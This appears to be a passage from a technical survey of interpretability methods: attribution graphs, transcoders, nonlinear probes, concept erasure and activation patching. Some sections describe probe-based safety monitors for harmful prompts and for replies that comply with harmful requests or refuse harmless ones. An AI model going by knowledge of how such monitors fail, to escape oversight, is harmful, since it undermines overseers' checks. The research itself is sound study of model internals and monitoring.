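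Interventions on the original model supported the graph. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 weakened the whole path for the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The experiment also showed that Ameisen and colleagues, relying on text examples alone, had mislabeled a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as one for sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake only because they could test the latent on every pair of two-digit numbers, and such exhaustive testing is impossible for most concepts.

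The links in a graph do not show whether a latent computes an AND or an OR. Suppose latent t receives an input of 1 from each of two latents when they are active. With a threshold of 1.5, t activates only if both are active, and with a threshold of 0.5, either is enough, but the links look the same in both cases. Shi and colleagues point out that the link calculation assumes t is already active and leaves out its threshold. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to suppress one input at a time.

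For multi-step concepts, a graph can show the path as well as the order of the steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to many behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the question about Dallas, where one path runs through Texas to Austin.

CLTs also shorten the paths from prompt to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path had 2.3 links with a CLT, compared with 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a seven-link chain of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduced to latents in layer 1.

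The CLT may have removed some real detail. In the separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction.

### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally" because that token also followed "Aunt".

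The gap matters more in multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)" but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The graph can omit the main step in computing a concept that depends on how positions relate to each other.

Error nodes are another gap, because they affect later latents but have no explanation. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

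The graphs also omit inactive latents by default. This hides cases in which the model answers because something has suppressed its "can't answer" latents.

Even the links shown in a graph are hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed individual latents and compared the effects on later latents with the influence that the graphs predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting activation changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains of steps.

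Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, provides a more direct check. Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small and studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", whose mechanism earlier research had partly identified. In this mechanism, certain neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

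The CLT contained latents that favoured large numbers, but some did so regardless of the starting year. One could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, which suggests that the CLT may split the comparison into many narrow cases, much as SAEs tile a curve. But Goodfire chose the latents from the graph for a single starting year, 11, and examined them one at a time, so the latents might still perform the full comparison together.

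### When a transcoder skips a step

A transcoder can also produce the right outputs by a method the original model doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this for a single layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately, yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). On varied data, a transcoder learns these two ReLU terms for each input. But if 5% of the data repeats one example, in which the first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, it also learns a latent for that exact combination.

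This happens because, on the repeated example, the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active latent than for three. The transcoder has effectively learned a three-way AND that the original layer never computes, so a conjunction in a graph may come from the transcoder rather than the model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the penalty also encourages CLTs to skip intermediate steps. The argument uses a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is −1 or 1. The first layer has four neurons:

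- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and k = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and k do the same for c and d. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + k − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly with no active latents in the second. Eight latents in the first layer formed a lookup table, and their decoder vectors wrote the final answer directly. The real network, however, cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

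A simplified version of the shortcut uses four latents such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each input whose answer is 1. It agrees with the network on all 16 inputs but differs on some inputs outside that set.

| a − b | c − d | e + f + g + k | Network's output | Shortcut's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

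The last row requires an input outside the training set, such as a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1. A graph based on the shortcut would predict the wrong output for that input.

One objection is that a sparsity penalty should favour the real steps, because a shallow circuit usually needs more latents than a deep one. The researchers reply that once an early latent is active, giving it extra decoder vectors for later layers adds very little to the penalty.

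This applies both to CLTs that limit the number of active latents and ignore the length of their decoder vectors, and to CLTs trained with the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use. That penalty joins all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and measures its length. Four perpendicular components of length 1 give a total length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents would have a combined length of 4. The penalty then multiplies this length by the latent's strength and applies tanh, which levels off, so further length adds even less to the penalty. The crosscoder penalty described earlier adds the lengths for each layer, so it gives no such reduction.

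The researchers thought that adding the lengths was also the most promising remedy, but they had not tested it. One person who tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. This informal result suggests that the discount may not be the main cause.

Some readers questioned whether a skipped step matters if the outputs are right, and suggested testing the CLT on new inputs instead. The researchers agreed that this test would be useful but held the CLT to a stricter standard. Two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers, and a CLT is meant to show which method the model uses.

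The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the answer in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, but with separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

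The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a passage from the MIT software licence. The CLT graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. Separate transcoders also revealed latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". They also affected verb forms in an invented licence, so the model probably uses a general representation of verb form that the CLT missed.

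These results do not establish how often CLTs skip real steps. Nobody knows the complete mechanism in Gemma, and separate transcoders may add steps that the model does not perform. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table needs unusually few entries.

A more decisive test would prevent a later layer from reading an earlier layer's output, while leaving both layers' outputs in the residual stream. The model would still answer correctly under cross-layer superposition, because the layers work independently, but not if the answer required a two-step computation.

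Olah instead proposes changing the training objective so that the transcoder must match both the MLP's output and its Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the false latent from the absolute-value example. A perfect match may be undesirable in a language model, though, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that do not belong to the feature under study.

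### Linking the latents of neighbouring layers

Sparse-to-sparse learning (S2S) gives each layer its own latents and trains them to predict those of the next layer. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, introduced the method, which has two phases:

1. Train a sparse dictionary at each layer, with 64 active latents, to predict the next layer's activation. The last dictionary instead learns to match the model's output probabilities.
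2. Reduce the number of active latents to 32 and retrain the dictionaries one at a time, from the last layer back to the first. Each dictionary's predicted activation goes through the next layer's encoder, and training brings the resulting latents closer to the ones that the real activation produces.

Kaneko and colleagues measured the links between layers by taking the dot product of each latent's decoder vector with the next layer's encoder vectors. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links accounted for 54.5% of the total absolute weight, compared with 37.4% for crosscoders and 34.4% for CLTs. Links are easier to follow when the weight is concentrated in a few of them. One latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into separate latents for what someone said and who said it.

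Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours S2S, because its training objective directly rewards such links. Crosscoders and CLTs use one latent to cover several layers, so their latents have less need for a clear successor in the next layer.

Steering provides a more independent comparison. Kaneko and colleagues adjusted the strength of each method so that all of them changed the model's output probabilities equally. S2S then gave the largest improvement in 15 of 16 tests, which covered sentiment and truthfulness in eight models. In GPT-2 Medium, it changed the average probability of positive sentiment by 0.186, compared with 0.167 for crosscoders and 0.160 for CLTs. The gains are consistent but modest, and methods that change output probabilities equally may still have different side effects.

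An S2S latent predicts only the next layer, so it cannot skip layers as a CLT latent can. It could still learn a false mechanism within a single step, because S2S also rewards sparse predictions. Each prediction uses the activation at only one token position, so it cannot use information that attention is about to bring from other positions.

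## Nonlinear probes: reading more, and the risk that the probe does the work

A nonlinear probe can recover information from an activation that linear probes miss, such as the XOR of two stored features or the later tokens of an onion code. But a probe that can combine features may also compute a combination that the model never computed, so a higher score does not always mean we have learned more about the model.

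### From one direction to a neural network

The smallest step beyond a single linear probe is to train several and combine their outputs with a rule. In Othello-GPT, for example, a researcher could tell whether a disc is black by taking the XOR of the outputs of a probe for "mine" and a probe for whose turn it is.

A quadratic probe can learn such a rule from examples. It computes

hᵀAh + w·h + b,

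where hᵀAh is a weighted sum of the products hᵢhⱼ of all pairs of entries in h. XOR needs only one product. If x₁ = v₁·h and x₂ = v₂·h, then

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, confirmed this on synthetic 64-dimensional activations, where a quadratic probe read XOR with 100% accuracy and a linear probe with 50.1%. The linear probe did not even reach the possible 75%, because ordinary training leaves its weights close to zero when the two classes have the same mean.

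A full quadratic probe has a separate weight for every pair of entries. A low-rank version keeps only r products of two linear scores:

α₁(u₁·h + c₁)(v₁·h + d₁) + … + w·h + b.

One such product (r = 1) is enough for XOR. Higher-degree polynomials multiply three or more entries together. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) keeps these polynomials small by writing them as sums of powers, λ(u·h)ᵏ for degree k. Squares can still express products, since xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². An MLP probe uses thresholds instead, and can compute XOR with two hidden units, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

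The table gives the number of parameters for an activation with 4,096 entries.

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Quadratic, one product | 12,292 |
| Quadratic, 64 products | 528,577 |
| Quadratic, full | 8,394,753 |
| Degree 5, 64 powers per degree | 1,052,929 |
| Degree 5, full | about 10¹⁶ |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 4,098,001 |

Full quadratic probes are already impractical for fairly small models. Lee and Kondor could not train one within their compute budget at 768 dimensions.

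Quadratic probes cannot read some codes. In the two-token onion code, the four states lie on a line, and the second token's value changes three times along it. A quadratic function changes sign at most twice along a line, so reading the second token requires a polynomial of degree three or more. Reading a third token, stored at a hundredth of full size, would require degree seven. This may help explain why a standard nonlinear probe failed on the small recurrent networks, while a probe that removed one token at a time succeeded.

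Lee and Kondor also give a theoretical reason to prefer polynomials. Rotating, stretching or shifting a model's final activations doesn't change its output if the output weights change to match. A family of probes should therefore be able to read the same concepts after such a change. They prove that, among families built as weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions, only the polynomials up to some degree have this property, with linear probes as the degree-one case. A probe restricted to 50 chosen products of entries lacks it, because a rotation turns each product into a mixture of many. The exact symmetry holds only at the last layer, so the argument is weaker for the middle layers, where researchers do most of their probing.

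### How much nonlinear probes gain

Oldfield and colleagues used WildGuardMix to compare probes that detect harmful prompts. The dataset has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade safety filters. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, whereas an attention-pooling probe would learn which positions to weight. The table gives F1 scores on the test set.

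| Model | Linear | Low-rank quadratic | MLP | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |

The degree-5 probe scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than the linear probe on three models and no higher on Qwen3-30B. With 1,700 test prompts, sampling error alone is nearly one point, though testing all probes on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise. On held-out prompts from the training set, the degree-5 probe was 1.85 points better on Qwen3-30B, so some of its extra flexibility probably went to fitting patterns specific to the training data. The gains were larger for some categories of harm, reaching 10%.

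The polynomial can also save computation. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part first, then freeze it and add one degree at a time. A monitor can evaluate the linear part on every prompt and compute the higher terms only when the result is uncertain. With suitable thresholds, this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

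They also present the polynomial as easier to interpret than an MLP, because its quadratic part splits into contributions from pairs of entries. For a request asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the linear and quadratic terms gave a total score of 18.11, but the most influential pairs added only 0.005 each. The decomposition is exact, but it has so many small contributions that it is hard to understand.

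Lee and Kondor found much larger gains on a task that requires a product of two features. A subject and verb agree in number if both are singular or both are plural, which is the opposite of XOR. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties of single words on three small Pythia models. They applied these probes to a subject and a verb, then trained a second classifier on the resulting 60 scores. The table gives the AUROC for agreement.

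| Second classifier | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Quadratic, one product | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Quadratic, full | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |

The linear classifier probably beat chance because singular words are more common, so pairs that agree are most often both singular. The full quadratic classifier, with 1,830 inputs and only 4,000 training pairs, was nearly perfect on the training data but did worse than a single product on new pairs. Multiplying the two words' raw activations entry by entry, without the 30 probes, gave an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.72.

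The same approach improved a safety monitor for mismatched replies, where the model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A mismatch is the XOR of harm and refusal, and adding one product term raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.906 to 0.976.

For many concepts, a linear probe was just as good as a quadratic one. In Pythia-70M, a linear probe identified whether a single word was singular or plural with 91.9% accuracy after 38 seconds of training, while a full quadratic probe reached 91.7% after 44 minutes. For three-way conjunctions such as "plural noun used as an object", quadratic classifiers improved the AUROC by at most 0.02, as expected from the geometry of AND.

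### Who computed the concept?

In the agreement experiment, Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb from different sentences so that the probe could not use clues about which sentence they came from. Pythia had therefore never processed the two words together. It supplied the grammatical number of each word, and only the probe compared them. The result shows that a quadratic probe can compute agreement, but it is not evidence that Pythia represents it.

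Probes on a single activation can have the same problem. Suppose one network stores x₁ and x₂, and another also computes their XOR and writes it along a separate direction. A quadratic probe reads XOR perfectly in both networks, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a network computed XOR. A linear probe reads XOR only in the second network. Its success is informative because it can't compute XOR from x₁ and x₂ itself, although even a linear probe can find combinations that random weights produce by accident.

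In the extreme case, the probe learns the whole task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn anything that depends on the input. This may be how an MLP probe outscored the model on geography prompts. A flexible alignment map creates a similar risk in causal experiments.

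#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. They created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and using that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

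| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better on real tags, but it memorised random tags far more easily. Reducing it to ten hidden units left its accuracy almost unchanged and made it much more selective. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), so the choice of layer also depended on the measure. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity.

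High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe has memorised labels for individual words, but the probe may still have combined features itself. A quadratic probe with one product term has too few parameters to memorise thousands of random tags, so it would probably be selective, yet it can compute an XOR that the model never computed.

Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because accuracy on the random tags depends on how clearly the model encodes word identity as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one.

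A control task also has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at the same position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes did better than the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they had detected something besides position.

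#### Counting the cost of extraction

Another approach is to measure how hard a concept is to extract. The simplest way is to plot accuracy against the size or degree of the probe. Description length, often called MDL, combines accuracy and the amount of training data into one number. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations and retrains the probe as labels arrive. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

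Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first probe guesses at chance for 100 examples, which takes 1 bit per label, and then gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9. Encoding all the labels takes 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. The second probe guesses at chance for 500 examples and then gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99, for a total of 500 + 500 × 0.0145, or about 507 bits. The second probe ends up more accurate, but by this measure the first extracts the concept more easily.

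Description length penalises memorisation because random labels take many bits to encode until the probe has been trained on each case. But a short description doesn't show that the model computed the concept. A probe can easily learn XOR from two clear features because it needs only one product. Lee and Kondor tested classifiers on sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." The classifiers received only the scores of three linear probes, one per letter. At every layer tested in two Pythia models, they needed polynomial degree one for AND, two for XOR and three for the XOR of all three, which are the degrees these functions logically require. Because the classifiers received only those scores, the test would have missed an XOR that Pythia had written along a separate direction.

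A nonlinear probe is more informative when it does no better than a linear one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks trained on formal tasks such as parity and bracket matching. In one transformer layer, a linear probe scored 0.961 and an MLP probe scored 0.969. In another case, the linear probe scored only 0.560, and the MLP scored slightly lower, at 0.525. Linearity was therefore probably not why the linear probe failed there, although a different nonlinear probe might still have succeeded.

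### Features stored linearly but not readable linearly

A linear probe can also fail on a feature that the network stores as a direction. The capacity bounds of Garg and colleagues show how much storing features linearly can differ from reading them linearly. The table applies their formulas to a million features, but the formulas leave out unknown constants, so the numbers show only rough scale.

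| Dimensions for m = 1,000,000 features | k = 10 active | k = 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for a nonlinear decoder: k log(m/k) | 115 | 921 |
| Necessary for linear probes: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Enough for linear probes: k² log m | 1,382 | 138,155 |

If the constants were all 1, linear probes could recover every feature from an activation with 4,096 entries when ten features are active at once. With 100 active, linear probes could not recover every feature, but a nonlinear decoder still could. Among the sets of feature values that reproduce the activation exactly, that decoder searches for the one with the smallest total size.

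A linear probe's failure is therefore not enough to show that a concept is stored nonlinearly, because interference from other features may be hiding an ordinary direction. Adding that direction would still strengthen the concept, so the concept could be easier to steer than to read.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding an offset and an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, does not improve much on the linear bound. This result covers the encoder of a standard SAE and a single neuron in the model's next layer. A nonlinear probe might therefore recover a feature that the next layer can't read in one step. They leave open how much a two-layer decoder could recover.

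The bounds are for the worst case, where probes for all features must work on every input with at most k active features, but a real concept may be easy to read on most text. The nonlinear decoder in the theorem also uses the direction of every feature, which an MLP trained on labels for one concept isn't given. The theorem shows that hidden linear features are possible, but not how common they are in language models.

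### What remains after erasure

Another approach to the same problem is erasure, in which a researcher removes whatever one kind of probe can read and then trains a new probe on what remains.

Projecting out a probe's direction is often not enough to remove the concept. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probe (1, −1) read "cat" perfectly. Removing that direction moves the four kinds of text onto a line, at (0, 0) for neither concept, (0.5, 0.5) for cat only, (1, 1) for happy only and (1.5, 1.5) for both. A new linear probe can still classify three of the four correctly, and a cubic one can classify all four. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction.

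LEACE removes all linearly readable information in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two classes, it combines the difference of means, v = μ₁ − μ₀, with a Fisher-type probe, w = Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is here the covariance of all the activations:

h′ = h − v · [w·(h − μ)]/(w·v).

Here μ is the overall mean. The probe w measures how much of the concept is present, and the formula subtracts that amount along v. In the cat example, this removes the cat concept and leaves happiness unchanged. It maps "happy only" and "both" to (1.5, 1), and the other two kinds of text to (0.5, 0).

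After LEACE, the two classes have equal means, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. But if a network stores x₁ and x₂ and the concept is their XOR, the means are already equal, so LEACE removes nothing and a quadratic probe still reads the XOR perfectly.

Kernel-based erasure tries to close this gap by adding nonlinear functions of the activation, such as products of its entries, as new coordinates and applying linear erasure in the larger space. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that two such methods, KCE and kSAL, protect only against linear probes in the chosen larger space. A probe that combines the new coordinates nonlinearly may still recover the concept.

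Akbari and colleagues tested five earlier methods, including kSAL and INLP, on BERT, an older language model. They used each method to remove gender from biographies while preserving profession, and to remove race, as indicated by dialect, from social media posts while preserving other information. They then tried to recover the removed attribute with several nonlinear probes and reported the most accurate. Even with the best earlier method, the probe identified the attribute with accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance in versions of BERT trained further on the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance in the original model.

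Their own method, Obliviator, also uses kernels but trains an encoder to reduce a measure of dependence called HSIC. For n examples, the estimate is

trace(KHLH)/n²,

where K records how similar each pair of encoded activations is, L does the same for the labels, and H subtracts averages. With suitable kernels, the true HSIC is zero only if the activations and labels are independent, in which case no probe of any kind could work. Obliviator brought the tested probes close to chance on all three datasets. The cost to other information depended on the model. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B, it could remove gender with only a small loss of accuracy on profession when it had the profession labels during erasure.

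The guarantee applies to the true distribution, but the method works with an estimate from finite data. Tests with probes are also incomplete. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its erased activations with several kinds of probe. On one dataset where chance was 50.1%, an MLP reached 52.9% and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. On another, the MLP did slightly better than the nearest-neighbour classifier. Using either probe alone would therefore have underestimated what remained on one of the datasets.

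Nonlinear erasure methods can also leave linear signals behind. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the distributions of the classes. Its standard form had trouble removing strong linear signals, which also weakened its nonlinear erasure. Applying the method in stages worked better.

If a nonlinear probe can still predict a concept after linear erasure, the model may have stored the concept in a nonlinear form, or the probe may be reconstructing it from other features. In the biographies, for example, the probe could predict gender from a combination of profession, hobbies and family details, even if the model has no separate nonlinear code for gender. Erasing those features too would make the probe fail, but it would also damage information the researcher wanted to keep.

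Successful erasure also does not show whether the model used the concept, unless the model can continue running from the edited activation. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, so the next layer may not be able to accept it. *MANCE* instead restricts each erasure step to directions in which the model's activations naturally vary, which reduces damage to other information.

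## Causal interventions: testing what the model uses

To find out whether a model uses a concept, an experimenter has to change something inside the model while it runs and see whether the output changes as expected. Steering and erasure insert values that the experimenter has calculated and that the model might never produce itself. Activation patching instead inserts a value that the same model computed for a different input.

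### Activation patching and interchange interventions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source) and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head's output or the residual stream at one layer and position.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the base), but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
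3. Let the later layers run as usual and check the answer.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to name the city.

An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a specific hypothesis, stated as a small algorithm with intermediate variables. The experimenter sets one of the algorithm's variables to its value for the source, keeping everything else from the base, and then replaces the part of the model's activation that supposedly holds that variable with the same part from the source run. The hypothesis passes if the algorithm and the model give the same output for every pair of inputs. Engels and colleagues made swaps of this kind when they moved a weekday to another day's position on the circle.

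The choice of input pairs determines what the test can distinguish. Suppose a network's output is on only when features a and b are both present, and a researcher wants to know what one location in the network represents. The table shows the output after swapping the activation at that location, with inputs written as (a, b).

| Base | Source | Location holds a AND b | Holds a | Holds b | Holds nothing relevant |
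|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | on | off | on | off |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | off | on | off | off |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | on | on | off | off |

In the first row, swapping the AND changes it from 0 to 1 and turns the output on. Swapping feature a replaces a 1 with another 1, so the output stays off. In the second row, the source's AND is 0, so swapping it leaves the output off. Swapping feature a gives the base the one feature it lacked, which turns the output on.

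One pair is not enough to identify what the location holds. If the output stays off in the first row, the location could hold *a* or nothing relevant. The second row distinguishes these two cases, but in both rows a location holding *b* would give the same results as one holding the AND. The third row distinguishes *b* from the AND.

Even all three rows together can't show whether a location holds only the AND or the entire state, because swapping the entire state always gives the source's output, which here equals the source's AND. Telling the two apart requires a task whose output also depends on something else. For example, suppose the network answers "yes" or "no" to an English question and "oui" or "non" to a French one. If the source is French and the base is English, swapping only the AND can change "no" to "yes", but swapping the entire state changes it to "oui".

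### Why patching one component at a time misleads

Researchers often look for important components by comparing a clean run, in which the model shows some behaviour, with a corrupted run, in which it does not. They can restore a component by copying its clean activation into the corrupted run, or corrupt it by copying in the other direction. The two tests give different results when components work together.

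| The behaviour needs | Restore one | Restore two | Corrupt one | Corrupt two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two components | still absent | returns | lost | lost |
| Either of two components | returns | returns | remains | lost |
| Any two of three components | still absent | returns | remains | lost |

When a behaviour needs both components, restoring one at a time makes each look irrelevant, although corrupting either removes the behaviour. The pattern reverses when either component is enough. In the last row, both single-component tests miss all three components, so using the two tests together does not solve the problem.

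Backup components are a common version of the "either" case. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites earlier evidence that some components of language models are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another one. The disabled component then looks unimportant even if the model relies on it in ordinary use.

The same problem arises when a computation is spread over several layers. In the split AND circuit described earlier, layer 5 adds 0.6 and layer 6 adds −0.6 when only x₂ is present. When both features are present, they add 1 and 0. Suppose the base contains only x₂ and the source contains both. Copying only layer 5's output gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and copying only layer 6's output gives 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Neither total occurs in a normal run. Copying both outputs gives the correct value, 1.

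Joint interventions avoid these errors, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million sets of three. Each set can also act at many token positions.

A hypothesis about a network's algorithm limits the search to the variables in that algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄), where each x is a list of four numbers. One candidate algorithm first computes the two equalities and then compares them. To test it, they swapped the value of the first equality in a third of cases, the second in another third, and both in the rest. When swapping both, they could take each value from a different source. Two variables can be swapped in only three combinations,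 but ten can be swapped in 1,023.

### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention requires a way to swap one variable without swapping the rest of the activation. This would be easy if each variable had its own neurons, but models usually spread a variable over many. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns where the variable is:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
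2. Multiply the base and source activations by a matrix R, which at first is random. R is orthogonal, meaning that it can rotate or reflect activations but not stretch them.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Undo the rotation, run the rest of the model, and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the two agree more often, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

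The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on held-out pairs after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

DAS is still a linear tool. With one dimension, it finds a direction v of length one and replaces the base activation h_b with

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v,

where h_s is the source activation. This is steering with a strength that depends on the two inputs. The same vector v reads the value and writes it. With more dimensions, DAS swaps the contents of a flat subspace that is the same for every input. It can therefore find the plane of the weekday circle, but not an onion code, where the subspace edits of Csordás and colleagues failed in the smallest networks.

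In the networks that compared two equalities, DAS worked much less well at the third layer than at the first. The two equalities may no longer be separate variables by then, or the network may still hold them but in a nonlinear form. Researchers can test for a nonlinear form by replacing the rotation with a more flexible alignment map, but such a map creates a new problem.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

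An alignment map φ can be any invertible function. The experimenter computes φ(h) for both inputs, swaps some coordinates between them and applies φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks for φ. With these maps, the drop at the third layer disappeared and the scores were nearly perfect at every layer.

They also proved that, without limits on φ, a perfect score says nothing about the algorithm. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

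- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every input gives a different activation at each layer.
- At each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task passes every interchange intervention for some choice of φ.

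The proof works by turning φ into a lookup table. We number the four inputs of the AND network above: 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). φ sends the activation for input n to the coordinates (n, n), so each coordinate identifies the whole input. If the base is input 3 and the source is input 4, swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 3). No ordinary input produces this pair, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused activation. We can choose one that turns the output on to show that the first coordinate holds the AND, or one that leaves the output off to show that it holds a.

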